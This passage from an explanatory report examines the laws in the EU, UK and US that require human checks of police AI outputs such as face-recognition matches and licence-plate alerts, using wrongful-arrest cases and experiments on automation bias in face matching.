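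The Act is clearer about predicting crime. It bans assessments of a person's risk of offending that rest solely on profiling or personality traits. As WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains, the ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The word "already" means that police need these facts before they use the software, and an officer's agreement with a profile does not count as one.

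### Who must approve the search itself

The Act also requires a human decision before police run some searches. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it prohibits police from using live identification in public places, with three narrow exceptions that member states may adopt. These cover searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and finding suspects in listed serious offences. A general watchlist of people wanted by the courts, of the kind British forces use, would not qualify.

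A court or independent authority must authorise each live use on the basis of objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, police must stop at once and discard the data.

For retrospective searches, police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person need approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval when they are trying to identify a possible suspect for the first time, provided that they rely on objective facts that can be checked and that relate directly to the crime. The search for the shop robber is exempt because the film shows a robbery and the detective is trying to identify the robber. Most searches like the ones that led police to Choudhury and Dillon are also exempt. For these searches, the safeguards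 apply afterwards, when people check the result.

Police must record each retrospective use in the case file, whatever its purpose. That would make it harder to conceal a search from the defence.

### The older rule on automated decisions

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how European police handle personal data. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise such decisions, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

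This rule covers more technology than the AI Act's clauses on biometric identification, because it also applies to number-plate matches and risk scores. It is also weaker, because a parliament can authorise the automated decision and the person's right to human intervention may help only after police have acted.

A 2023 judgment of the European Union's Court of Justice may have strengthened the limits on automated decisions in policing. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and similar wording in the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law. The court held that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score when accepting or refusing a customer. If the same reasoning applies to policing, an officer's routine approval of whatever a risk score suggests might not make the decision a human one.

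### What applies now

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to police from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, legislators postponed the high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They said technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article.

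| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive: limits on solely automated decisions | May 2018, through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 5: limits on live identification and crime prediction | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 4: support for staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: oversight, two-person verification, limits on retrospective searches | 2 December 2027 |
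| The same duties for older systems that public authorities use, if nobody significantly changes their design | 2 August 2030 |

A police force that puts a face-search system into service in November 2027 and does not change its design would therefore have until August 2030 to introduce two-person verification.

The training requirement is also weaker for now. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee a specific level for any individual, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until Article 26 applies, the AI Act does not require the officer who reviews a face match to reach any particular standard, though national law may require more.

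### Can a law make people resist automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, as far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see several obstacles to enforcing it.

The Act expressly requires only providers to make it possible for operators to be aware of automation bias, which may put the duty on the wrong organisation. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and accountability, as well as to the design of the screen. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the police force decides how many matches an operator must review on a night shift. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading the duty into Article 26 as well, so that the "necessary" training for police staff would cover automation bias.

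Awareness is also a state of mind, so a provider could put a warning in the manual and claim to have done its duty. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires effective oversight, which means the measures have to work. Someone must then prove that the measures failed, and one bad decision is rarely enough. An operator who wrongly accepts Carter may have deferred to the software, or may have found two similar faces hard to tell apart. Recreating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the working conditions and use time stamps to check whether operators were paying attention.

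Proving bias also requires knowing what the unbiased answer would have been. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness standard of 80%, but the person overseeing the system may still judge the process fair. This is less of a problem for face matching, because two pictures either show the same man or they don't. It applies fully to risk scores, because if police watch a man closely and he commits no crime, nobody can tell whether the score was wrong or the attention deterred him.

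Operators can also overcorrect. If a provider has made them very suspicious of the system's matches, they may reject correct ones and miss a wanted man. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may tolerate such errors to keep decisions in human hands. They add that overcorrection can also violate the rights of the people affected.

A regulator can test a whole system of human oversight without having to prove what any one officer was thinking. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. In an invented example, operators examine 100 pairs of pictures of different people, labelled as software matches, and another 100 equally difficult pairs without the label. If they wrongly accept 30 of the labelled pairs and 18 of the others, the label accounts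 for about 12 errors in every 100, which is a measure of automation bias.

This answers the objection about proof better for a regulator than for someone who has been arrested. A test can show that a force's operators defer to the software too often, but it can't show that deference caused a particular arrest. Laux and Ruschemeier leave open whether standardised tests will become available and prove useful in court. They propose that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to the latest research on automation bias.

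Legislators can also regulate what people do instead of what they are aware of, as the two-person rule does. An inspector can count the names in a log, but the log will show full compliance even if both people sign from habit.

### Britain: reasonable suspicion and the Bridges judgment

POST notes that Britain has no primary legislation specific to facial recognition. Police rely on common law, general statutes, codes and their own policies. The College of Policing, the professional body for officers in England and Wales, provides procedural guidance.

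In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 requires an officer making an arrest without a warrant to have reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence and to believe that the arrest is necessary. The Act does not specify what evidence the officer must have. A face match can contribute to suspicion, and the Act does not require anyone to check the match first.

The suspicion must, however, be the arresting officer's own. In *O'Hara*, a 1996 case from Northern Ireland, the House of Lords held that an officer could base that suspicion on a colleague's briefing, but that an order to arrest was not enough by itself. This matters when one force arrests someone for another, as Hampshire did for Thames Valley. A court could ask whether the Hampshire officers' suspicion was still reasonable after Choudhury offered them evidence of his alibi.

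The leading case on facial recognition is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the force's use of live cameras, and the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds in August 2020. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. Its assessment of the effects on data protection was deficient. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as the public sector equality duty required. (POST describes the ruling as one about covert use, but South Wales Police had deployed the cameras openly.)

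The Court of Appeal considered the human check under the equality duty. South Wales Police pointed out that officers acted on an alert only after a person had reviewed it, and the lower court had given weight to this. The Court of Appeal did not accept this review as a substitute for investigating bias. It observed that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers, which is why judges warn juries about eyewitness identification.

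British forces nevertheless used a similar argument when they lobbied to keep the national database's biased settings. After *Bridges*, a force cannot assume that a human check satisfies its duty to investigate bias. But the court did not specify how an operator should compare two faces, how long the comparison should take or what training it requires.

### "Meaningful human involvement"

The Data Protection Act 2018 put the Law Enforcement Directive's rule on automated decisions into British law, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote that rule. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether there was must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, a factor that applies more readily to a risk score than to a face match.

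Police may fully automate a decision that has a significant adverse effect and uses sensitive data, such as biometric data that identifies a person, only with the explicit consent of the person affected or where the law requires or authorises it. With less sensitive data, such as a number plate, they may automate a significant decision if they inform the person affected and allow that person to make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Police may dispense with these safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision afterwards, as soon as reasonably practicable.

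The word "meaningful" should exclude an officer who clicks "confirm" without looking. It is less clear that the word helps someone in Choudhury's position, because officers did compare his pictures, but badly. He has an argument if "meaningful" covers the quality of the comparison. But if it requires only that a person with the power to refuse considered the match, a careless decision still counts as a human decision, and he must rely on the law of arrest or the equality duty.

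### The plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that it would replace what it called a "vast patchwork" with a specific law. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police use of facial recognition will have to be proportionate and intelligence-led, so officers will use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This addresses the *Bridges* court's concern about where police put their cameras. Police technologies will also need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race.

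A new watchdog will advise on standards and scrutinise what forces do. In extreme cases it could take enforcement action that leads a court to ban a force from using the technology. The government will consult the watchdog on a statutory code of practice that every force must follow.

The announcement contains no draft clauses and no duty to verify a match. It mentions a human decision only in a supporting statement from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who assumes that "a real police officer" will make the final decision. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, policing minister Sarah Jones said in October that the Police Reform Bill would introduce the framework.

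Members of the public who took part in the government's consultation wanted regular audits and specialised training in handling misidentifications. The code would be a natural place for such rules. It could specify who compares the images, whether a second person repeats the comparison without knowing the first result, and what other evidence an officer needs before making an arrest.

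## What do United States law and police policy require before officers act?

No U.S. federal statute requires police to check an AI output before acting on it. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, requires reasonable suspicion for a brief stop and probable cause for an arrest, wherever the information came from. Several states and cities have their own rules for facial recognition matches, and the strictest require more than the courts have so far.

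### Is it settled that a match is not enough?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a match can supply probable cause without corroboration. A match alone is not enough in states whose legislatures have said so. Writers on wrongful arrests often treat the question as settled. Biometric Update, for instance, asserts that "by law" a match cannot supply probable cause without corroboration, without naming a law.

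The general standard of probable cause doesn't settle the question either. It requires a fair probability, judged on all the circumstances together, which is more than mere suspicion but less than the proof needed for a conviction. Courts have never fixed a percentage. A match is one of the circumstances, and its weight depends on the search that produced it. In the imaginary shop robbery, Carter was at best one of about 17 people above the threshold, a chance of roughly 6%, which few judges would call a fair probability. The case would be harder to decide if a sharp photograph had returned one candidate from a small database.

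Police officers sometimes say that a facial recognition match needs corroboration. In a Nevada lawsuit over the arrest of a man named Killinger, the complaint says the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest required corroboration and had none, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The testimony helps Killinger's case but does not bind other officers.

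### Denise Green and the plate nobody read

The best-known appeals ruling on an unverified alert is *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, written by Sessions (2014) for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers nine western states. Late on 30 March 2009, a licence plate reader on a San Francisco patrol car misread the plate on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which belonged to a grey truck that police were looking for.

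The officers in the patrol car had a prisoner with them, and the plate reader's photograph was too blurred to make out. They radioed the number, and a dispatcher confirmed that it was wanted. A nearby sergeant saw that the first three characters on Green's plate matched. He never read the rest, even while he waited behind her at a red light. At least four officers stopped Green at gunpoint, and the sergeant handcuffed her while she knelt. He ran the full plate and found the mistake only after searching her and the car.

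San Francisco trained its officers to verify a hit in two steps: read the plate by eye, then confirm that the number is on the wanted list. Nobody did the first step, and the dispatcher did the second correctly but with the wrong number. The sergeant assumed that the officers in the patrol car had read the plate because they hadn't said otherwise, and the department had no policy on who should do this.

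The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) concluded that an alert without human verification "is not enough to pull someone over". The opinion only partly supports that reading. Sessions wrote that an unconfirmed hit does not by itself create reasonable suspicion, but he drew this from the evidence in the case and noted that the city did not contest it. A police force with a more accurate reader could still argue otherwise. The two sides instead disputed whether the sergeant could reasonably rely on his colleagues' silence, and the appeals court left that to a jury.

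Sessions also wrote in the ruling that the sergeant could certainly have relied on the officers in the patrol car if they had looked at the plate and misread it. American officers may generally act on a colleague's information when it is reasonable to do so. Because the legal test is whether the acting officer's belief was reasonable, one officer's careless check can protect another who relies on it.

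Even if the hit had been correct, the officers might still have needed probable cause, because using guns and handcuffs can turn a stop into an arrest. The Ninth Circuit allows such tactics on reasonable suspicion only in special circumstances, for example when the person resists or police have information that the person is armed. Green had cooperated throughout, and nothing suggested that she had a weapon.

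### What the court left undecided about Porcha Woodruff

Woodruff's lawsuit did not produce a ruling on whether a face match and a line-up together amount to probable cause, because her lawyer declined to argue the point.

*Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the facial recognition search that led police to Woodruff. After a carjacking in January 2023, a Detroit investigator searched using a low-quality still of a woman whose hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. He received 73 candidates and narrowed them to Woodruff. A colleague reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it, but the court found no evidence of how he had excluded the other 72. The victim then picked Woodruff from a line-up that included an eight-year-old mugshot of her.

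Police had another way to find the woman. Two days before the detective requested a warrant, officers arrested the man driving the stolen car. He recognised the woman in the picture as "Trinidad Trinity" and said they were friends on Facebook.

A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant. When the detective met Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, the detective saw at once that police had the wrong woman, but by then she could no longer override the match. She believed she could not disregard a valid warrant, she failed to reach the prosecutor, and a magistrate told her only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss it. Woodruff left custody on bond that evening and went to the hospital, where staff treated her for contractions. The charges remained for another 19 days.

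Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but ruled for the detective. Under the law she applied, a challenge to the warrant's validity had to rest on what the application contained, not on what more investigation would have shown. Woodruff's lawyer cited no applicable law requiring the detective to investigate further when she knew of nothing that pointed to innocence. Police records mentioned a tattoo on Woodruff's arm, but the detective had seen none on the woman in the film. The judge reasoned that a tattoo might be small, faded or out of view, and that omitting the tattoo from the application was at most negligent.

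This gives police little legal incentive to look for contrary evidence. A detective who conceals an alibi from the magistrate risks losing a lawsuit, and can avoid that risk by never asking whether the suspect has one.

The ACLU had made a different argument, that the line-up was unreliable because the software had picked a lookalike. The judge found this fairly convincing but could not consider it because Woodruff's lawyer had rejected it. She added in a footnote that qualified immunity would probably have protected the detective anyway. Under this doctrine, officials don't have to pay damages unless earlier law had made clear that what they did was illegal, and no one had shown her a case that would have warned a detective about relying on a face search. Lawsuits that end on other grounds don't set a precedent that would warn later detectives. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Woodruff's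 lawyer planned to appeal.

### What the judge who signs the warrant gets to know

A judge can also check a face-search match, but only if police disclose it. In February 2024 a Cleveland detective investigating a fatal shooting asked for a warrant to search the flat of Qeyeon Tolbert. He wrote that police had "received an identification" through the Fusion Center, a regional intelligence office, but omitted that the identification came from Clearview AI's face-search software and that the centre's report told investigators to treat it as a lead and verify it independently.

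In *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), officers found a pistol and a tracksuit like the gunman's. The trial judge excluded the evidence, comparing the source to an anonymous informant. An Ohio appeals court reversed that decision and sent the case back because the trial judge had not made the findings that the law requires.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a court that finds a deliberate or reckless falsehood in a warrant application disregards the falsehood and asks whether the rest still shows probable cause. Ohio also forbids police to present an important inference as a fact. In *Castagnola* (2015), the state's Supreme Court said that an inference matters more the closer it is to the question before the judge and the more complicated the reasoning behind it. The inference that turned "The software rated this man as similar" into "police have an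 identification" seems important by both measures.

Applying the *Franks* test is much like removing the software's suggestion from the file and seeing what evidence remains. In Tolbert's case, a fair amount remains. Cameras filmed the gunman near Tolbert's building, and days later police watched a man with the same build, clothing and walk go in and out of its front entrance. Tolbert's lawyers replied that the footage from the night of the shooting never showed the gunman entering that building, but showed him using a different one on the same street.

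By April 2026 the state was appealing again. In *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU asked the court to uphold suppression, arguing that the remaining facts could not justify the search and that the software had returned "multiple photos of multiple people". Earlier, in *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the ACLU of Ohio had taken up the comparison with an anonymous informant. The comparison is fair, but it supports a corroboration requirement rather than a ban, because police may act on an anonymous tip once they have confirmed enough of it.

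A lawyer can raise any of this only if the defendant learns about the search. The ACLU's brief cites a *Washington Post* investigation of more than 1,000 criminal cases in 15 states, which found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. New Jersey's Supreme Court has ruled on what the defence should receive in *State v. Miles*, a murder case. According to EPIC, a privacy group that supported the defence, the court rejected a fixed checklist but held that a fair trial will usually require at least basic information about the search.

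### What the states make a person do

State statutes differ in whether they regulate the person who checks the match or what police may do with the result.

Washington's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" when an agency uses facial recognition for decisions with legal effects, including in criminal justice. The reviewer must be trained and have the "authority to alter the decision under review". Operators must learn what the system can and cannot do and how to interpret its output. These rules are close to Europe's requirement of competence, training and authority, and a quick glance might satisfy either. In 2022, Colorado adopted much the same model as Washington's. Utah's 2021 law is more specific about the comparison, requiring a trained employee to compare the faces and get a second trained person's opinion before telling investigators of a probable match.

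Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, sets stricter limits on how a facial recognition match can be used. A match may not be the "sole basis" for probable cause or a positive identification, and police need additional, independently obtained evidence. Prosecutors may use the match to support a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, but not to prove guilt at trial. Police may not tell a witness before a line-up that software picked out the suspect. This removes one source of pressure on the witness, but the suspect will still look like the offender, which could still mislead the witness.

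Washington and Colorado also use the "sole basis" wording, which has the same weakness as "solely" in European law: a detective who adds a line-up can say that the match was no longer the only basis. In a letter to the state police, the ACLU of Maryland pointed out that warnings against relying on a match alone had long been standard, and that in most of the known wrongful arrests police had received one and proceeded anyway. Maryland's phrase "independently obtained" gives a defence lawyer a better argument, that the shopkeeper's identification of Carter was not independent because the shopkeeper was responding to the resemblance the software found.

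Virginia's 2022 law goes further by forbidding police to include a match in an application for a search or arrest warrant, so they must have enough evidence without it. But the rule can also hide from the magistrate how police found a suspect. If police show Carter to the shopkeeper because of a match, the magistrate reads that a witness chose him but not why he was in the line-up, and so cannot discount the identification. Tolbert's lawyers complained about this kind of concealment.

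Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, proposes requiring warrants for face searches. A warrant could prevent searches made for trivial reasons but not false matches, because the judge would sign it before there was any result to examine.

The remedies vary even more than the duties. In Virginia, an operator who breaks the agency's policy or runs an unauthorised search commits a misdemeanour and must retrain, and a second violation leads to dismissal. Washington's statute names no penalty of its own, and a defendant's most direct use of its "sole basis" rule is to argue that an arrest or warrant lacked probable cause. But a breach of state law does not automatically violate the Constitution. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an arrest supported by probable cause was constitutional even though state law did not allow it. Whether a court excludes the evidence may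 therefore depend on the state's own rules.

### Detroit closes the line-up loophole

When Detroit adopted its first facial-recognition policy in 2019, it said a match could not be the sole basis for an arrest. Woodruff's arrest in 2023 satisfied that rule because police also had a line-up.

The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 closed this gap. Police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based on a face-search lead "in combination with a lineup identification" unless they have "additional independent reliable evidence", according to the policy as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. They also need independent evidence connecting a person with the crime before they can put him in a line-up on the software's suggestion. So the detective in the shop robbery would have to find Carter's phone near the shop, or something comparable, before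 showing his picture to the shopkeeper.

The Detroit settlement requires officers who ask for a warrant to disclose that they used facial recognition and what might have made the result unreliable. It also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. The court can enforce these terms for four years, which gives them more force than an ordinary police policy that a chief can rewrite. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports that the city's rules also provide for weekly reports to the civilian police board and penalties up to dismissal.

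Detroit police have since almost stopped using facial recognition. They ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

The settlement probably explains a good part of the fall in searches. Detectives gain less from a search if they must find independent evidence anyway, and they have more paperwork to complete. Falling crime can't explain much of the decline, because Detroit's homicides fell by about a fifth between 2023 and 2024, while searches fell by 72%. But searches were already declining before the settlement, and publicity about Woodruff's lawsuit in 2023 may have made detectives cautious. Detroit also has access to the Michigan State Police's system, so some searches could have moved there, which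 would account for some of the decline unless the city's count includes every search made there on its behalf.

The numbers are very weak evidence of whether the human check improved. Nine searches might have produced one lead because examiners now reject weak candidates, because the pictures were poor, or because the people in them were not in the database. A year without a known wrongful arrest would not prove much either. If one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest both before and after the new rules, there would still be about a 91% chance that nine searches led to none. Running fewer searches does protect people, because police who don't search cannot act on a false match. To measure the harm from searching less, the city would need to know how many unsolved crimes a search would have helped to solve, which cannot be worked out from the search counts.

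All nine requests in 2025 concerned black males. The three people Detroit police are known to have wrongly arrested after a face search, two men and a woman, are also black.

### Federal guidance stops at federal agencies

The main federal guidance on government AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It lists several law-enforcement uses, including biometric identification, as presumptively high-impact. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and an agency's chief AI officer may waive some of them with a written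 justification.

The memorandum binds federal agencies such as the FBI, but not city police departments or county sheriffs. A local force may copy it, and a federal agency could write similar terms into a grant or data-sharing agreement, but the memorandum itself does not add those terms.

The words "principal basis" could also leave a gap within the federal government. An agency that calls every match a lead might argue that no match is ever a principal basis for anything. The presumption makes that argument harder, but Woodruff's case shows why the gap matters. Detroit police also called her match a lead, and she would not have been in the line-up without it.

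### A model policy for a local force

*Police AI Policies* offers local forces a template for a general AI policy, with ten provisions covering face search, plate readers, threat detection and other systems. Under the template, each agency would appoint a chief AI officer, who may be an existing employee. This officer must ensure that staff receive training in using the systems, "including verifying or corroborating system outputs if applicable".

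The clause puts one named person in charge of training, but it is poorly worded, because "or" would let a force teach its officers to compare faces very carefully without ever teaching them to look for phone records. The template does not specify how an officer should verify an output, whether a second person must repeat the check, or what standard an operator must reach. It notes that individual systems may need their own policies.

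Its other safeguards mostly create records. If an investigation leads to a prosecution, police must name the AI system in the case file and describe its role. Under that rule, Tolbert's lawyers would have known about the search from the start. An officer who submits a report written with AI must certify that they reviewed it for accuracy. The chief AI officer must audit the systems' logs every year, which can reveal an unauthorised search but not a careless comparison. Misuse can lead to suspension or dismissal.

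By 2010, the International Association of Chiefs of Police had a more exact model policy for licence plates, which Sessions quotes in *Green*. It tells officers to compare the plate on the vehicle with the number the system read before they begin a stop, and to check the plate's current status when circumstances allow. Officers can follow this instruction while waiting at a red light, and supervisors can check afterwards whether they did.

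## How well do people catch a face-recognition system's mistakes?

Faces are harder to check than licence plates, which an officer can compare one character at a time. People easily match pictures of someone they know. With strangers, they commonly get 10% to 20% of comparisons wrong even when the pictures are good, and over 30% when the pictures vary as much as they do in real work, according to *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022). Psychologists have since tested how seeing a computer's answer first affects people's own answers, and how often people notice that the computer is wrong.

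### Telling faces apart and leaning towards "same"

An operator who compares Carter's photograph with the still of the robber can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The pictures show the same man | The pictures show different men |
|---|---|---|
| Operator says "same" | Hit: the robber's name goes forward | False alarm: an innocent man's name goes forward |
| Operator says "different" | Miss: police lose a good lead | Correct rejection: the innocent man drops out |

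A single accuracy figure combines missed matches and false matches, so psychologists use two other measures. Sensitivity is how well an operator distinguishes pairs of pictures that show the same person from pairs that don't. Response bias is how readily the operator says "same", whatever the pictures show. An operator who said "same" to every pair would never miss a true match but would have no sensitivity.

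Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They first convert each rate to a z-score, its position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means guessing. A negative c means that the person leans towards "same", and a positive c means a lean towards "different". These three invented operators are equally good at telling faces apart:

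| Operator | Says "same" to true matches | Says "same" to wrong matches | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Out of 100 innocent candidates, the strict operator sends 7 to the detectives and the lenient one sends 31. A police chief could protect many innocent people by telling operators to reject a match unless they are sure. But the operators would also miss more offenders, because the instruction would make them more cautious without making them better at telling faces apart.

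### Choosing from a candidate list

In 2015, White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on a task similar to a police search. According to Carragher and Hancock's summary, commercial software searched a database of millions of images and returned the eight faces most like each probe image. Participants picked the right person only 45% of the time when he was on the list, and correctly rejected the whole list only 45% of the time when he was absent. In more than half of the trials where he was absent, they therefore chose the wrong person. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work made errors on more than half of the trials, as students did.

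When the person in the image is not in the database, the operator's only correct answer is "none of them". That answer is difficult to give because the software has just searched millions of faces for the most similar ones. Heyer and colleagues found in 2018 that both novices and professional facial reviewers made more errors as the number of candidates grew. The Detroit investigator who settled on Porcha Woodruff had started with a list of 73 candidates.

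### When the computer answers first

Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments on a simpler task, deciding whether two faces showed the same person. They recruited adults in Britain online, roughly 50 for each group. Everyone judged 84 pairs without the computer's help. For another 84 pairs, some saw "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different" before they answered, while a control group saw that the computer was offline.

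The answers came from a real face-recognition algorithm, which had classified all the pairs correctly. The researchers reversed some of its answers to create mistakes. In most experiments, they chose pairs close to the algorithm's threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail.

| What the volunteers worked with | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
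| Accurate system, verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Accurate system, verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Fairly accurate system, accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Fairly accurate system, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| System wrong only on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| System wrong only on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
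| Poor system, accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor system, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every good system improved people's answers, but each group using one was still less accurate than the system itself. The average volunteer would have done better by copying all of the system's answers.

Automation bias explains only a small part of that gap. With the most accurate system, volunteers who saw only its verdict got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong. The system was wrong on two pairs, so at most two of those errors can have come from following it. Volunteers made the other twelve or so by rejecting correct answers, even though the researchers had told them how accurate the system was. The poor system also did not measurably reduce volunteers' accuracy, even when the researchers said only that it would be right on "most" trials.

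People still accepted some of the system's mistakes. When the most accurate system wrongly labelled a mismatched pair "same", people's accuracy on that pair fell by about 15 percentage points from its unaided level, or by 12 points after allowing for the change in the control group. That estimate rests on only two pairs of faces. The experiment with easy pairs gives better evidence because it used 16 wrong labels, all on pairs that about nine in ten people had judged correctly alone. Accuracy on those pairs also fell, though by less than on the hard pairs. Carragher and Hancock had expected people to correct these obvious errors and so outperform the system.

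These results don't show that police should rely on the software alone. The test pictures were fairly sharp and showed faces from the front, and exactly half of the pairs matched. The accuracy figures also treat a missed match and a false alarm as equal errors, but in policing a missed match loses detectives a lead, while a false alarm may put an innocent person in a cell. An operator who wrongly rejected twelve correct matches but caught both false ones would score poorly on this test but could still be useful.

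Telling people to ignore the computer does not stop its mistakes from affecting their decisions. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) put labels on pairs of faces and found in three experiments that people were less accurate when the label was wrong. The labels affected decisions even when people were told to ignore them, as Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. After a round in which every label was correct and people received feedback on their answers, they relied on the labels more and made more errors when wrong ones appeared. An operator who sees months of correct matches could come to rely on the system in the same way.

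Kokje and colleagues ran three further experiments using real mistakes made by an openly available algorithm, which was right about 93% of the time. In the first, 94 students judged 192 pairs of faces. They did 19.3% better when the algorithm was right than when it was wrong, and when it was wrong they did worse than their average without help. Faces that confuse an algorithm may also be harder for people, which could explain part of that drop. Carragher and Hancock avoided this problem by testing each pair both with and without the computer's answer.

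The students also saw different claims about the algorithm's accuracy (95%, 70% or unknown), although the algorithm never changed. The claims did not significantly affect their performance. Carragher and Hancock likewise found that disclosing the true accuracy did not matter. An operator can't work out from an overall accuracy rate whether a particular match is wrong.

### When wrong matches are rare

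In most of these tests, half the pairs were mismatches. Operators watching live alerts see a much smaller share. In Western Australia's trial, 9 of 292 alerts were wrong, and in London, 10 of 2,077 were. People who see errors this rarely may stop expecting them.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave volunteers a test in which only 16 of 160 pairs of faces were mismatches. The volunteers lived in London, and the faces reflected the city's ethnic mix. They judged each pair alone and then again with the output of a real algorithm, which made no errors on these faces. The researchers told the volunteers that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

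Both groups improved by almost the same amount, and nobody reached 100%. People who saw only the verdicts were more biased towards answering "match", so they were more likely to miss a mismatch. Their confidence also rose by about the same amount for every pair, whereas people who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold.

However, bare verdicts may not have caused the lean towards "match". A separate group of 111 people judged the same faces without a computer, and their bias did not differ significantly from that of people who saw verdicts. More likely, the many true matches encouraged everyone to say "match", and seeing scores made people less inclined to. The experiment also can't show how well people catch a system's mistakes, because this system made none.

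The evidence is mixed on whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. In an earlier experiment that Mueller and colleagues cite, people missed nearly 50% of mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatched, but 25% when half were. Kokje and colleagues tested mismatch rates of 50%, 10% and 5% and found no significant effect on accuracy, though people again leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare. Their rarest condition contained just two mismatched pairs, too few to rule out an effect.

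*You shall not pass* reports more generally that people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was less common. If that holds for police, someone checking live alerts would tend to let the occasional wrong one through, while someone working through a long candidate list, where nearly every face is wrong, would tend to overlook the right one. But White's participants chose wrong faces from lists very often, probably because a list lets people compare candidates and settle on the best match.

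### Random scores and invented biographies

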